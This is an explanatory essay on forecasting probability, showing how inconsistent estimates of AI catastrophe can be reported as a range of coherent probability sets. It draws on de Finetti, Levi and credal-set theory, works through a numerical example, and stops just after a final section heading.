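# Reporting inconsistent AI risk probabilities as a range of consistent ones

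## When probabilities about AI catastrophe conflict

People who study the risks of advanced AI often estimate the probability that it causes a catastrophe, such as human extinction or humanity permanently losing control over its future. This estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", a label that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes as wry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01%, for the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

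Some people who give a direct probability of AI catastrophe, or overall estimate, also work through the danger in steps. They estimate how likely very capable AI is by some date, how likely such AI is to pursue goals nobody intended, and how likely a catastrophe is after that. These are step estimates, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The laws of probability limit which overall and step estimates are consistent with each other, and a forecaster's numbers often violate those limits. Sometimes it is clear which number should change. When it is not, one option is to find all the consistent sets of probabilities that respect the forecaster's judgments as far as possible, and to report the range of answers those sets give instead of a single figure.

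### Credence and the laws of probability

A credence is the strength of a person's belief, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is sure of being alive, fairly confident of still being alive at the next conference, and less confident that the talk there will go well. A person's credence in the claim A is usually written P(A).

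The laws themselves are short. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives, every probability lies between 0 and 1, a claim that holds in every possible case has probability 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true:

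P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero.

If A has probability 0.5, and A and B together have probability 0.1, then B has probability 0.2 given A. Turning the formula round yields the multiplication rule, which extends to as many steps as anyone likes:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

P(A and B and C) also cannot exceed P(C). Whenever C is true, it is true either together with A and B or without at least one of them. These two cases exclude each other, so P(C) is the sum of their probabilities, neither of which can be negative. For example, nobody can consistently think a flood caused by a burst dam is more likely than a flood of any kind.

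Credences are coherent if a single probability distribution (an assignment of probabilities to all the possible cases) could yield all of them, and incoherent otherwise.

### Why incoherence counts as a fault

The words "coherent" and "incoherent" in this sense go back to *La prévision* (1937), by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The best-known argument for being coherent, the sure-loss argument, is older. The English philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in 1926, and de Finetti later gave it its standard form. De Finetti treated a credence as a price. As Wheeler explains in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, someone with credence 0.7 in a claim values a ticket that pays 1 euro if the claim is true, and nothing if it is false, at exactly 70 cents, and has to buy or sell it at that price, whichever an opponent chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's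 supplement on Dutch Book arguments gives the case of a person with credence 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. That person pays $1.02 for two tickets, one on each side, that each pay $1 if they win. Exactly one will win, so the person loses two cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and any prices that break the laws of probability provably allow one. Lehman and Kemeny separately proved the converse in 1955, that coherent prices never allow a Dutch book when the number of bets is finite.

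A person with inconsistent probabilities won't necessarily lose money. They can refuse to bet, or may never meet an opponent sharp enough to combine the bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an opponent who took the other side of each bet would give them a sure gain. Many philosophers therefore treat the monetary loss as an illustration of a different problem. Ramsey thought it absurd that a person's choice should depend on the precise form in which the options were offered. The two tickets together are equivalent to a dollar, but the person pays more than a dollar because they are sold separately. This inconsistency is a defect in the credences taken together, and it doesn't show which one is mistaken. Fixing it doesn't guarantee good judgment either, since 0.5 and 0.5 would be coherent, but so would 0.99 and 0.01.

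De Finetti's second argument doesn't involve bets. Each credence gets a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. Credences of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation get a total penalty of 0.5002 whichever is true, while 0.5 and 0.5 get 0.5. Wheeler notes that the two arguments pick out the same credences as faulty, so every incoherent set has an alternative with a lower penalty in every possible case. Some evidence suggests that coherence is linked to accuracy in real forecasters too. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, describe earlier research in which group judgments became more accurate when the coherent members got more weight. An incoherent forecaster is thus somewhat more likely to have made a mistake, but the incoherence doesn't show where the mistake is.

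### Four numbers that do not fit

An invented case makes the problem concrete. Let T be the claim that transformative AI, AI able to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, arrives by a given date. Let M be the claim that this AI is misaligned, so that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and let D be the claim that an AI catastrophe happens. One forecaster gives these credences:

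- P(T) = 0.8
- P(M given T) = 0.4
- P(D given T and M) = 0.25
- P(D) = 0.02

By the multiplication rule, the first three probabilities imply a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.08 that transformative AI arrives, it is misaligned, and a catastrophe follows. This is only one way an AI catastrophe could happen, so P(D) must be at least 0.08. The forecaster's estimate of 0.02 is therefore inconsistent with the other three.

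The step estimates imply an overall probability of at least 0.08, so they conflict only with overall estimates below that. An overall estimate of 0.15 would have been consistent with them, since the remaining 0.07 could come from other routes to catastrophe, such as people using obedient AI systems to do enormous harm.

De Finetti's opponent can make money here as well, by using bets that lapse if some condition fails. De Finetti used these called-off bets to price conditional probabilities, and *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) explains how they work. The forecaster stakes 8 cents on T at a price of 0.8, which returns 10 cents if T is true. Those 10 cents then go on M at 0.4, which returns 25 cents if M is true, and the 25 cents go on D at 0.25, which returns a dollar if D is true. If T fails, the second and third bets lapse,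 and if M fails, the third lapses. In effect, the forecaster has paid 8 cents for a dollar that arrives only if T, M and D are all true. The opponent also pays the forecaster 2 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if D is true, which leaves the forecaster 6 cents down. If there is no catastrophe, the loss stays at 6 cents. If catastrophe comes through misaligned transformative AI, the forecaster receives one dollar and owes another, so the loss is still 6 cents. If it comes by some other route, the forecaster owes a dollar and receives nothing, so the loss is $1.06.

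Schervish and colleagues also treat incoherence as a matter of degree. They measure it by the size of the guaranteed loss (or the opponent's guaranteed profit) relative to the money each side puts at risk. A graded measure seems right for estimates this rough. If the steps had multiplied to 0.021, rounding would have been enough to explain the discrepancy, but a fourfold gap is harder to dismiss.

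The laws of probability rule out this combination of four numbers, but they don't determine which should change. Raising P(D) to 0.08 would remove the conflict without changing the other three. So would lowering P(T) to 0.2 (because 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.02), P(M given T) to 0.1, or P(D given T and M) to 0.0625. Many combinations of smaller changes to the four would also work.

Philosophers call requirements of this kind "wide-scope". In the standard example, someone believes they ought to do something but does not intend to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structural Rationality* points out that they could remove the mismatch either by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. The forecaster can likewise withdraw any one of the four numbers, since the remaining three are consistent with each other.

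Often there is a good reason to doubt one number more than the others. Perhaps the forecaster settled on 0.02 three years ago and has since seen relevant evidence, while the step estimates date from last week. Perhaps the 0.02 was a slip for 0.2. Or one figure may come from a method with a worse record, such as a quick guess rather than a careful count of similar cases. In these cases the forecaster should resolve the conflict by correcting the faulty number.

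Sometimes no such reason decides which probability to trust. Suppose the 0.8 rests on a reading of recent progress in AI, the 0.4 and 0.25 on arguments about how AI systems come by their goals, and the 0.02 on the thought that confident predictions of catastrophe have nearly always failed. Each has some support, and it is not obvious that any has more than the rest. One option is to adopt the coherent credences closest to the incoherent ones. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew starts from this idea in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), and notes that it requires a measure of distance between sets of credences. Different measures can give different repairs, so choosing which number to trust then depends on choosing a measure. The alternative is to keep many coherent repairs together as a credal set, a set of probability distributions that jointly represent one state of belief.

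### Conflicts that are only apparent

Two probabilities can look inconsistent when they are not, most often because "doom" has no fixed meaning. *Taboo P(doom)*, a forum discussion, criticizes the term for conflating extinction with disempowerment, and adds that some readers may take it for the probability that doom is already inevitable. Surveys use other definitions. For the expert panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which ran in May and June 2026, a catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. A forecaster can consistently give that a higher probability than extinction.

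In *what's the probability of a really bad outcome from AI?* (2023), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, of most humans dying within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%, and of humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years at 46%. These figures are consistent, though quoted separately they could be mistaken for three conflicting answers to one question. The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other ways of going wrong, such as a permanent dystopia. The 20% combines the same 9% with an 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano at 46% under the heading of extinction risk, and this kind of shortening can make someone's estimates look inconsistent or more pessimistic than they are.

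Probabilities can also seem to conflict because one of them has an unstated condition. In the discussion below the post, Christiano put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at about 50% if nobody makes any effort to avoid it, and at 15% all things considered. A person's numbers can also change from day to day. Christiano reported saying 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, sometimes because of new evidence but usually because the numbers express his belief only roughly. Credences from different days do not have to fit one distribution, since the person never held them all at the same time.

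The four invented numbers really conflict only if they pass the same checks. If the 0.02 had referred to extinction and the 0.25 to any catastrophe, they would not conflict, because an extinction risk of 0.02 is compatible with a catastrophe risk of 0.08 or more. They also would not conflict if the overall estimate stopped at 2040 while the steps ran to 2100. Below, D always means the same event over the same period, and the forecaster holds all four credences at once.

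A group's median answers can also conflict when no member has given inconsistent answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When the question was about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second event seems to be part of the first, so one person who held both credences would be incoherent. But no respondent saw both questions; 1,321 people answered the first and 661 others answered the second.

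The averages also conflict, at 16.2% and 19.4%. This could not have happened if one group of coherent people had answered both questions, because averaging preserves the rule that a part cannot be more probable than the whole. Chance differences between the groups do not easily explain the gap, which is two to three times what chance would typically produce in samples of this size. The wording of the questions probably contributed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

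Medians can conflict even when the same people answer every question and each of them is coherent. Suppose three forecasters agree that catastrophe can only come through transformative AI. The first gives 0.9 to its arrival and 0.1 to catastrophe given arrival, which makes 0.09 overall. The second gives 0.5 and 0.5, which makes 0.25, and the third gives 0.1 and 0.9, which makes 0.09. The medians are 0.5 for arrival, 0.5 for catastrophe given arrival, and 0.09 overall. The product of the first two is 0.25, nearly three times the median overall estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem when it estimated the share of all catastrophic risk that experts attribute to AI. It calculated the ratio for each respondent and then took the median.

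## The case for reporting every consistent set of probabilities

When nothing shows which of the forecaster's four numbers should change, the simplest response is to choose one way to make them consistent. The alternative is to keep a set of consistent versions, called a credal set, and report the lowest and highest answers from it.

### Credal sets, lower and upper probabilities

The term "credal set" comes from the American philosopher Isaac Levi, who began defending the idea in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold precise opinions. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest value any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Accounts of belief that allow such sets, or intervals, are called imprecise probability.

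The four simplest repairs of the running example each change one probability and keep the other three. Together they form a small credal set. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose catastrophe can come only through misaligned transformative AI, so P(D) equals the product of the probabilities of the three steps.

| Number changed | P(T) | P(M given T) | P(D given T and M) | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
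| P(D) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| P(T) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| P(M given T) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| P(D given T and M) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0625 | 0.02 |
| Lower to upper | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.0625 to 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.08 |

The lower probability of catastrophe is 0.02 and the upper is 0.08. The probability of no catastrophe runs from 0.92 to 0.98, because the upper probability of a claim equals one minus the lower probability of its negation.

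The philosopher Anna Mahtani gives the usual rule for reading such a set: whatever holds in every distribution holds of the person. In all four repairs, transformative AI is at least ten times as likely as catastrophe, so a forecaster who adopts the set thinks so too. But transformative AI is more likely than not in three repairs and unlikely in the other, so there is no answer to whether this forecaster thinks it more likely than not. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, likens this to a well-known treatment of vague words, on which "he is bald" is determinately true of a man only if it is true on every acceptable way of making "bald" exact.

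The ranges in the bottom row of the table don't show which values go together. Someone who saw only the ranges might combine a P(T) of 0.2 with a P(D) of 0.08, a pair that no repair produces. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating lower and upper figures as the belief itself. They summarize the set, so a forecaster who publishes a range should also publish the set or the rule that generates it.

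The range is the set of probabilities the forecaster may use, not an error bar around a hidden number. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, separates two readings of a set of distributions. On the "black box" reading, which borrows a metaphor from the statistician I. J. Good, a person has one precise credence but can't see it clearly, so the set lists guesses about what it is. Paul Christiano's answers of 50%, 66% and 33% on successive days might be rough guesses of this kind. On Levi's own reading, the person may use any distribution in the set, and there is no further fact about which one is right, so a forecaster could know their own mind perfectly and still have a range.

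### Reasons for not choosing one repair

Lowering P(T) from 0.8 to 0.2 means adopting a very different view of how soon transformative AI will come, but the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI progress. They have only multiplied three numbers and compared the result with a fourth. The other repairs would also change the forecaster's opinion about the world without new evidence. If the forecaster instead adopts the nearest coherent credences, they still have to choose how to measure distance. Levi thinks a person who sees the evidence perfectly clearly can still refuse to settle on a number, because any definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". He thinks even superhuman reasoners ought sometimes to have indeterminate credences.

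Levi's second argument is about how people could change their probabilities for a reason. Suppose someone holds one precise distribution and is considering switching to another. If they compare the two using the distribution they hold, they favor it from the start, and if they use the other, they have already switched. Levi (2002), in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, concludes that they can avoid begging the question only by moving to a state that rules out neither distribution. He considers an exact probability as opinionated as outright belief in a factual claim. To him, requiring one at all times is like forbidding people to suspend judgment about a hypothesis when no principle of logic favors either side.

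Two people who disagree can make the same retreat. In *Probability Logic and Logical Probability* (Levi, 2007), two inquirers who want to investigate something together keep the convictions they share and allow every probability function that either of them allows. Allowing more functions commits them to less, because they can assert only what holds under all of them. Suppose one inquirer accepts the first repair in the table and the other accepts the second. They can still assert that misalignment has probability 0.4 and catastrophe after it 0.25, because both repairs keep those figures. They suspend judgment on whether P(T) is 0.8 or 0.2, and therefore on whether P(D) is 0.08 or 0.02.

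This differs from giving up on probability. Levi opposes the sceptic who demands maximal doubt everywhere as firmly as the believer in exact numbers, and he means the retreat as a starting point for inquiry. *Conflict and Inquiry* (1986), a chapter of his book *Hard Choices*, draws on the philosopher John Dewey's idea that commitments which have worked well together can unexpectedly stop being jointly applicable, and that such conflicts provoke people to revise them. Dewey and Levi had values in mind, but the description also fits the forecaster's estimates, which caused no trouble until someone multiplied them. Bowen (2021) also treats suspended judgment as a definite attitude that imprecise credences should represent, and sees in it a principled way to weaken the demand for coherence.

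Levi would add more distributions to the table. He wants the set to include every weighted average of any two distributions in it, because the averages have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict". An equal average of the first two repairs looks like a reasonable compromise, since it gives a P(T) of 0.5 and a P(D) of 0.05 and leaves the 0.4 and the 0.25 unchanged. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* finds Levi's reasons for privileging averages less than clear, and points out that an average can lose something both sides agreed on. Suppose two people agree that serious accidents at two AI companies are independent of each other, but one gives each accident a probability of 0.2 and the other gives each 0.8. The equal average gives each accident a probability of 0.5 and both together 0.34, whereas independence would require 0.25.

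Mark Kaplan, another philosopher, objects to the false precision of a single number. He distinguishes being indifferent from being undecided. Someone who is indifferent between two things has concluded that they are equal, while someone who is undecided has not reached a conclusion. The two attitudes respond differently to small changes. We can ask the forecaster whether catastrophe is more likely than five heads in a row from a fair coin, which has a probability of about 0.03. One repair in the table makes catastrophe more likely than that, and three make it less likely. If we ask about four heads in a row instead, which is twice as likely, at about 0.06, the repairs divide in the same way. But a person who had judged catastrophe exactly as likely as five heads would have to judge four heads more likely than catastrophe.

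Defenders of precise credences often grant that real people don't have them, but say that people should still aim for them. Kaplan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, disagrees. He accepts a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads for a coin known to be fair, but thinks a person who ranked every pair of possibilities on poor evidence would be "not giving evidence its due". In his view, even a flawless reasoner would not have exact credences when the evidence is patchy.

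His complaint also applies to the forecaster's original estimates. The table lists 0.8, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.02 as exact values, but probably no one's evidence about AI catastrophe supports 0.02 over 0.03. If the forecaster meant only "somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1" by 0.02, the estimates would not conflict, because 0.08 lies inside that interval. Anyone repairing the estimates should therefore first ask how firmly the forecaster holds each number.

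### Are the ends of the range arbitrary too?

Anthony DiGiovanni has recently argued for indeterminate beliefs to readers who are used to quantifying their beliefs. One of his examples is the claim that pausing AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. A thoughtful person might have a credence in this claim of anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. According to DiGiovanni, people form credences by applying principles they endorse, such as fitting the evidence, preferring simpler hypotheses and deferring to those who know more. He argues that these principles rule out many credences but still leave more than one. To settle on a single number, the person has to weigh the considerations in one particular way with little or no reason for doing so.

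One objection to reporting an interval is that two arbitrary numbers are no better than one. DiGiovanni grants that nothing favors an endpoint of 0.45 over 0.42, but he distinguishes two kinds of arbitrariness. Epistemic arbitrariness occurs when a person adds something to a belief that their principles don't supply. Formalization arbitrariness arises in writing a belief down. A vague attitude has no sharp edges, so anyone who represents it by an interval has to choose where to put them, just as anyone who defines a heap of sand by a number of grains has to pick a number. He argues that someone who insists on a single credence commits both kinds, while someone who reports an interval can avoid the epistemic kind.

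A critic who discussed the argument with DiGiovanni doubted that there is a clean line between reasons that may narrow a credence and reasons that may not. Some reasons are solid and others are little more than hunches, and deciding how solid a reason must be takes judgment. DiGiovanni conceded that the weighing is fuzzy and not objective, but he thought it still favored intervals that narrow as the evidence gets weightier. He also denied that fuzziness gives any positive support to exact numbers. His reply seems right, though it leaves two careful people free to draw very different intervals from the same evidence.

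In the running example, the ends of the range follow from the forecaster's own numbers and a rule for which repairs to admit. Rounding 0.8 to 0.75 would move the upper end only from 0.08 to 0.075, which is harmless, but changing the rule can matter much more. For example, allowing catastrophe to come by other routes can raise the upper end far above 0.08. The forecaster therefore has to give reasons for the rule, because choosing it without a reason would bring back the arbitrariness that the range was supposed to avoid, this time in substance and not just in notation.

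### No distribution fits all the judgments

The proposal can be described as reporting every probability distribution compatible with one's judgments, provided those judgments are incomplete but not inconsistent. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey observed that people's actual preferences are fragmentary, and that such fragments determine infinite sets of probability functions, whereas a full ranking might determine only one. James Joyce turned a similar idea into a test in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Partial judgments are acceptable if they are coherently extendable, meaning that at least one complete and coherent assignment agrees with all of them.

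A forecaster who had given only the three step estimates would pass the test. If catastrophe can also come by other routes, they could set P(D) to 0.08 or 0.15, and each way of filling in everything they had left open would be one distribution in their credal set. Richard Bradley has proved a theorem that connects the test to credal sets. If a person makes judgments of the form "A is at least as likely as B", leaves some pairs unranked, and meets the usual axioms and an extendability condition, then there is a set of distributions such that the person ranks A at least as high as B exactly when every distribution in the set does.

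The forecaster with four numbers fails the test because no distribution agrees with all four. The set of compatible distributions is therefore empty and has no lowest or highest value to report. The forecaster has to withdraw something before there is a range. The rule for reading credal sets also fails, because every claim trivially holds in all members of an empty set, including both that catastrophe is certain and that it is impossible. In Levi's theory, too, an inconsistent commitment corresponds to the empty set.

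Levi's retreat doesn't settle what to withdraw. His two inquirers each hold a coherent position, so applying the retreat to a single incoherent forecaster requires first dividing the forecaster into coherent parties. Levi's argument supports including all the parties to a conflict, but it doesn't determine who they are. They could be four advisers who each trust a different three of the four numbers, since any three pass the extendability test. The table gives one repair for each adviser. They could also be two advisers, one who trusts all the step estimates and one who trusts only the overall estimate and has no view on the steps. With those two, P(T) could be anything from 0.02 to 1, although the forecaster had said 0.8.

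"Compatible with one's judgments" therefore needs a definition. A coherent completion is a full, coherent assignment of probabilities that fits the stated judgments as closely as a chosen rule requires. The rule might require keeping as many of the stated numbers as possible, or staying within some distance of them all. The proposal is to report the range of answers across all coherent completions, which is defined only once the forecaster has named the rule.

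It also matters when a forecaster chooses the rule for handling inconsistent estimates. Levi holds that someone with inconsistent beliefs has no usable standpoint from which to deliberate, a condition he calls epistemic hell. The philosopher Erik Olsson asked how such a person could ever reason their way out. In *Contracting from epistemic hell is routine*, Levi (2003) admits that they can't treat the retreat as a deliberate decision, but says they can follow a routine they designed earlier, while their beliefs were consistent. Levi was writing about full beliefs, and a forecaster with four clashing estimates is in less trouble because most of their other opinions are intact. His advice is still good for forecasters, because one who fixes the rule before doing the multiplication can't choose it to get a comfortable answer.

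The search for slips comes first, because keeping every repair can also keep mistakes. If the forecaster wrote 0.02 but meant 0.2, three of the four repairs in the table are based on a typing error. Correcting it to 0.2 removes the conflict, provided that catastrophe can also come by other routes. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, says that people should change their commitments only for good reason, but adds that good reasons may turn up often. A slip that nobody finds stays in the set and pulls down the lower end of the range. It would also survive in any single repair that kept the 0.02, and the reader would not know that the estimates had ever conflicted.

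The charge that the set doesn't describe what the forecaster believes is harder to answer. They believed all four numbers, and no distribution in the set contains all four. Levi understands belief as a commitment that a person undertakes to live up to, which can differ from what they are thinking. Suppose, as he does, that Jones is sure that Bill is Joe's father and learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is then committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if this hasn't occurred to him. In the same way, a person can be committed to a credal set without having thousands of distributions in mind.

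This answers the complaint that credal sets are psychologically unrealistic, but it doesn't show that the forecaster was committed to this set all along, because their original estimates didn't form a coherent position. The set is better presented as a revision the forecaster adopts on discovering the conflict. The honest way to report it is as what they can still defend, with the four original numbers beside it.

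### Ranges that come from thin evidence or disagreement

People also give ranges for AI risk for other reasons, often because they have little evidence. Joyce holds that a credence should be no sharper than the evidence requires. If all you know about a coin is that its chance of landing heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8, your credal set should cover that whole interval. Mahtani explains that some who accept credal sets hold only that imprecise credences are permissible, and would let you settle on 0.35. Either way, a wide range based on little evidence is not incoherent, and the person giving it has nothing to withdraw.

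Two identical ranges can have different causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin about bets on tennis matches. In one match, you have never heard of either player. In another, you know that one player is far better, but not which. You might give a wide range for the first server's chances in both. In the match between strangers, values across the range are all fairly credible, but in the mismatch the credible values lie near the two ends and those in the middle are unlikely. The forecaster's range is more like the mismatch. The original estimates support 0.02 and 0.08, but none of them supports 0.05, unless one accepts Levi's case for averages.

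Disagreement between people produces another kind of range. Yann LeCun's estimate of under 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy's of 99.9% span nearly everything from 0 to 1, but each man's own range may be narrow and his beliefs consistent. The spread describes the group, and perhaps nobody in it would accept that spread as their own view. It would become a credal set in Levi's sense only if the two agreed to suspend judgment and investigate together. A reader who trusted both equally might end up with a real conflict within their own beliefs.

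The cause of a range affects what could narrow it. If the cause is thin evidence, more evidence should help. The forecaster in the running example may already have plenty of evidence for the 0.8, but they lack a reason to trust one line of thought over another. They might find that the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe is weak evidence about a technology with no close precedent, and then withdraw the 0.02. If the range comes from disagreement between people, they would do better to look for the premise they disagree about. Three forecasters could each publish a range of 2% to 8% and need different ways to narrow it, so a range should be published with its cause.

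## How the consistent sets are calculated

In the running example, P(T) is 0.8, P(M given T) is 0.4, P(D given T and M) is 0.25 and P(D) is 0.02. Three rules for choosing which consistent sets of probabilities to include give different ranges for this example. The first rule drops one judgment at a time, the second spreads the correction over all four numbers, and the third loosens all four by the same factor until some consistent set fits.

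### Dropping one judgment at a time

Any three of the four numbers in the example are consistent, but all four together are not. The example therefore has four maximal coherent subsets, which are consistent sets of stated judgments that would become inconsistent if any other stated judgment were added. For each subset, the rule admits every probability distribution that agrees with it, then combines these distributions into one set.

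If catastrophe can come only through misaligned transformative AI, any three of the four numbers determine the fourth. Recalculating each number in turn from the other three gives four consistent sets, each with one number changed. P(D) is either 0.02 or 0.08 in these sets.

If catastrophe can also happen by other routes, the three subsets that contain the 0.02 still give a P(D) of 0.02, but they now set only a maximum for the missing step's probability. With the 0.8 dropped, for instance, P(T) can be anything up to 0.2, because other routes can account for whatever part of the 0.02 the steps do not. The subset with all three steps gives P(D) a minimum of 0.08 and a maximum that takes a short calculation to find.

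M is a claim about the transformative AI that T describes, so M can be true only if T is. That leaves six possible cases, with probabilities w1 to w6.

| Case | Probability | Value when P(D) is lowest | Value when P(D) is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, M and D | w1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| T and M, no D | w2 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| T and D, not M | w3 | 0 | 0.48 |
| T, neither M nor D | w4 | 0.48 | 0 |
| D without T | w5 | 0 | 0.20 |
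| Neither T nor D | w6 | 0.20 | 0 |

The task is to make w1 + w3 + w5, which is P(D), as large as possible while respecting these conditions:

- w1 + w2 + w3 + w4 + w5 + w6 = 1, with none of them negative
- w1 + w2 + w3 + w4 = 0.8
- w1 + w2 = 0.4 × (w1 + w2 + w3 + w4)
- w1 = 0.25 × (w1 + w2)

This is a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when every condition is also a weighted sum. A conditional probability is a ratio, so it has to be multiplied through by the probability of its condition, as in the last two lines, before it fits this form. The conditions here can be solved by hand. They fix w1 at 0.08 and w2 at 0.24, and they leave 0.48 to divide between w3 and w4 and 0.20 to divide between w5 and w6. Assigning all of the 0.48 and 0.20 to the catastrophic cases makes P(D) 0.08 + 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.76, and assigning none of it to them makes P(D)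 0.08. Every value in between is also possible. Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, derives this as a case of what de Finetti called the fundamental theorem of probability, that the coherent values for a further claim fill an interval. The whole range under this rule is 0.02 to 0.76, with a gap between 0.02 and 0.08.

An upper end of 0.76 would be absurd as a description of anyone's beliefs, because it requires an AI catastrophe to be certain both when transformative AI is aligned and when it never arrives. The range extends that far because none of the forecaster's four numbers covers those cases. If the forecaster adds that catastrophe has a probability of at most 0.05 when there is no misaligned transformative AI, those cases contribute at most 0.05 × 0.68 = 0.034, and the upper end falls to 0.114. Most of the width from 0.02 to 0.76 therefore comes from this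 missing probability, and only a little comes from the conflict among the four numbers.

Programs like this one grow quickly, since each new claim can double the number of cases. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, point to methods that add cases only when the calculation requires them and can handle thousands of stated probabilities. They also warn that, under the usual linear conditions, any conditional judgment counts as satisfied when its condition has probability zero. A forecaster who drops the 0.8 could then set P(T) to 0 and claim to have kept the 0.4 and the 0.25, although neither would constrain anything. Requiring P(T) to stay above zero prevents this, but P(T) can then approach the lower end of its range without ever reaching it.

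### Sharing the correction

De Bona and Finger observe that dropping a judgment is the same as widening it to the full interval from 0 to 1, and they call such repairs "abrupt". Someone who gives up a probability of exactly 0.8 for transformative AI may still think it fairly likely, and dropping the judgment discards that view too. A less abrupt rule allows every number to change a little.

The product of the three steps is four times the overall estimate, P(D). Suppose the forecaster divides the steps by a, b and c and multiplies P(D) by d, with each factor at least 1. The numbers are then consistent exactly when a × b × c × d = 4. A single repair applies the whole factor of four to one number. Halving P(T) and doubling P(D) also works, giving steps of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.25 and an overall estimate of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.04. The rule allows every such split, so P(D) can take any value from 0.02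 to 0.08.

On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling or halving counts as one unit, the gap is two units and every division spends exactly two. All the single repairs are equally large, and so is every combination. Other scales disagree:

| Repair | Change in probability | Factor in probability | Factor in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(D) from 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.06 | 4 | 4.3 |
| P(D given T and M) from 0.25 to 0.0625 | 0.19 | 4 | 5 |
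| P(M given T) from 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.30 | 4 | 6 |
| P(T) from 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.60 | 4 | 16 |

Measured in percentage points, raising P(D) is by far the smallest repair. That would be true of any chain of steps, because lowering one step by a point lowers the product by at most a point, and usually by much less. A rule that minimized the change in points would therefore always change the overall estimate, however strong the evidence for it. The logarithmic scale avoids this bias, but it treats a claim and its negation differently. It counts a rise in the probability of catastrophe from 0.02 to 0.08 as a fourfold change, but the matching fall in the probability of no catastrophe, from 0.98 to 0.92, as a very small one. Odds treat a claim and its negation alike. Nau reports that Lindley, Tversky and Brown, who devised a statistical method for reaching one best estimate, recommended the logarithm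 of the odds. Other distances include the Bregman divergences, a family of measures tied to rules for scoring forecasts, which Petturiti and Vantaggi (2021) use to correct incoherent assessments in *How to assess coherent beliefs*.

The set of shared repairs does not depend on the scale, which only affects which member of the set counts as the nearest. The set contains the completions that move each number only in a direction that helps restore consistency, and no further than necessary given the other numbers. De Bona and Finger define the same idea for intervals, calling a widening "dominant" if narrowing any one interval while leaving the others alone would bring the conflict back.

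Sharing can also change judgments that dropping leaves alone. In an example adapted from De Bona and Finger, a forecaster gives tomorrow a 0.6 probability of being warm and wet, 0.5 of being warm and dry, and 0.8 of being warm. The first two add up to 1.1, so they conflict, and dropping either one removes the conflict without changing the 0.8. But if the forecaster lowers the first two only until they add up to 1, warm weather becomes certain, so the 0.8 has to change too. This cannot happen in the running example, where all four numbers are part of the conflict from the start.

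The forecaster gave no estimate for other routes to catastrophe, and the two rules handle this gap in opposite ways. When the forecaster keeps all three steps, dropping lets other routes contribute as much as arithmetic allows, which is how P(D) reaches 0.76. Sharing adjusts the numbers only until they are consistent, so the steps account for all of P(D) and every other route gets probability zero. Hardly anyone believes either result, so the forecaster should estimate the other routes as well.

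### Loosening every number equally

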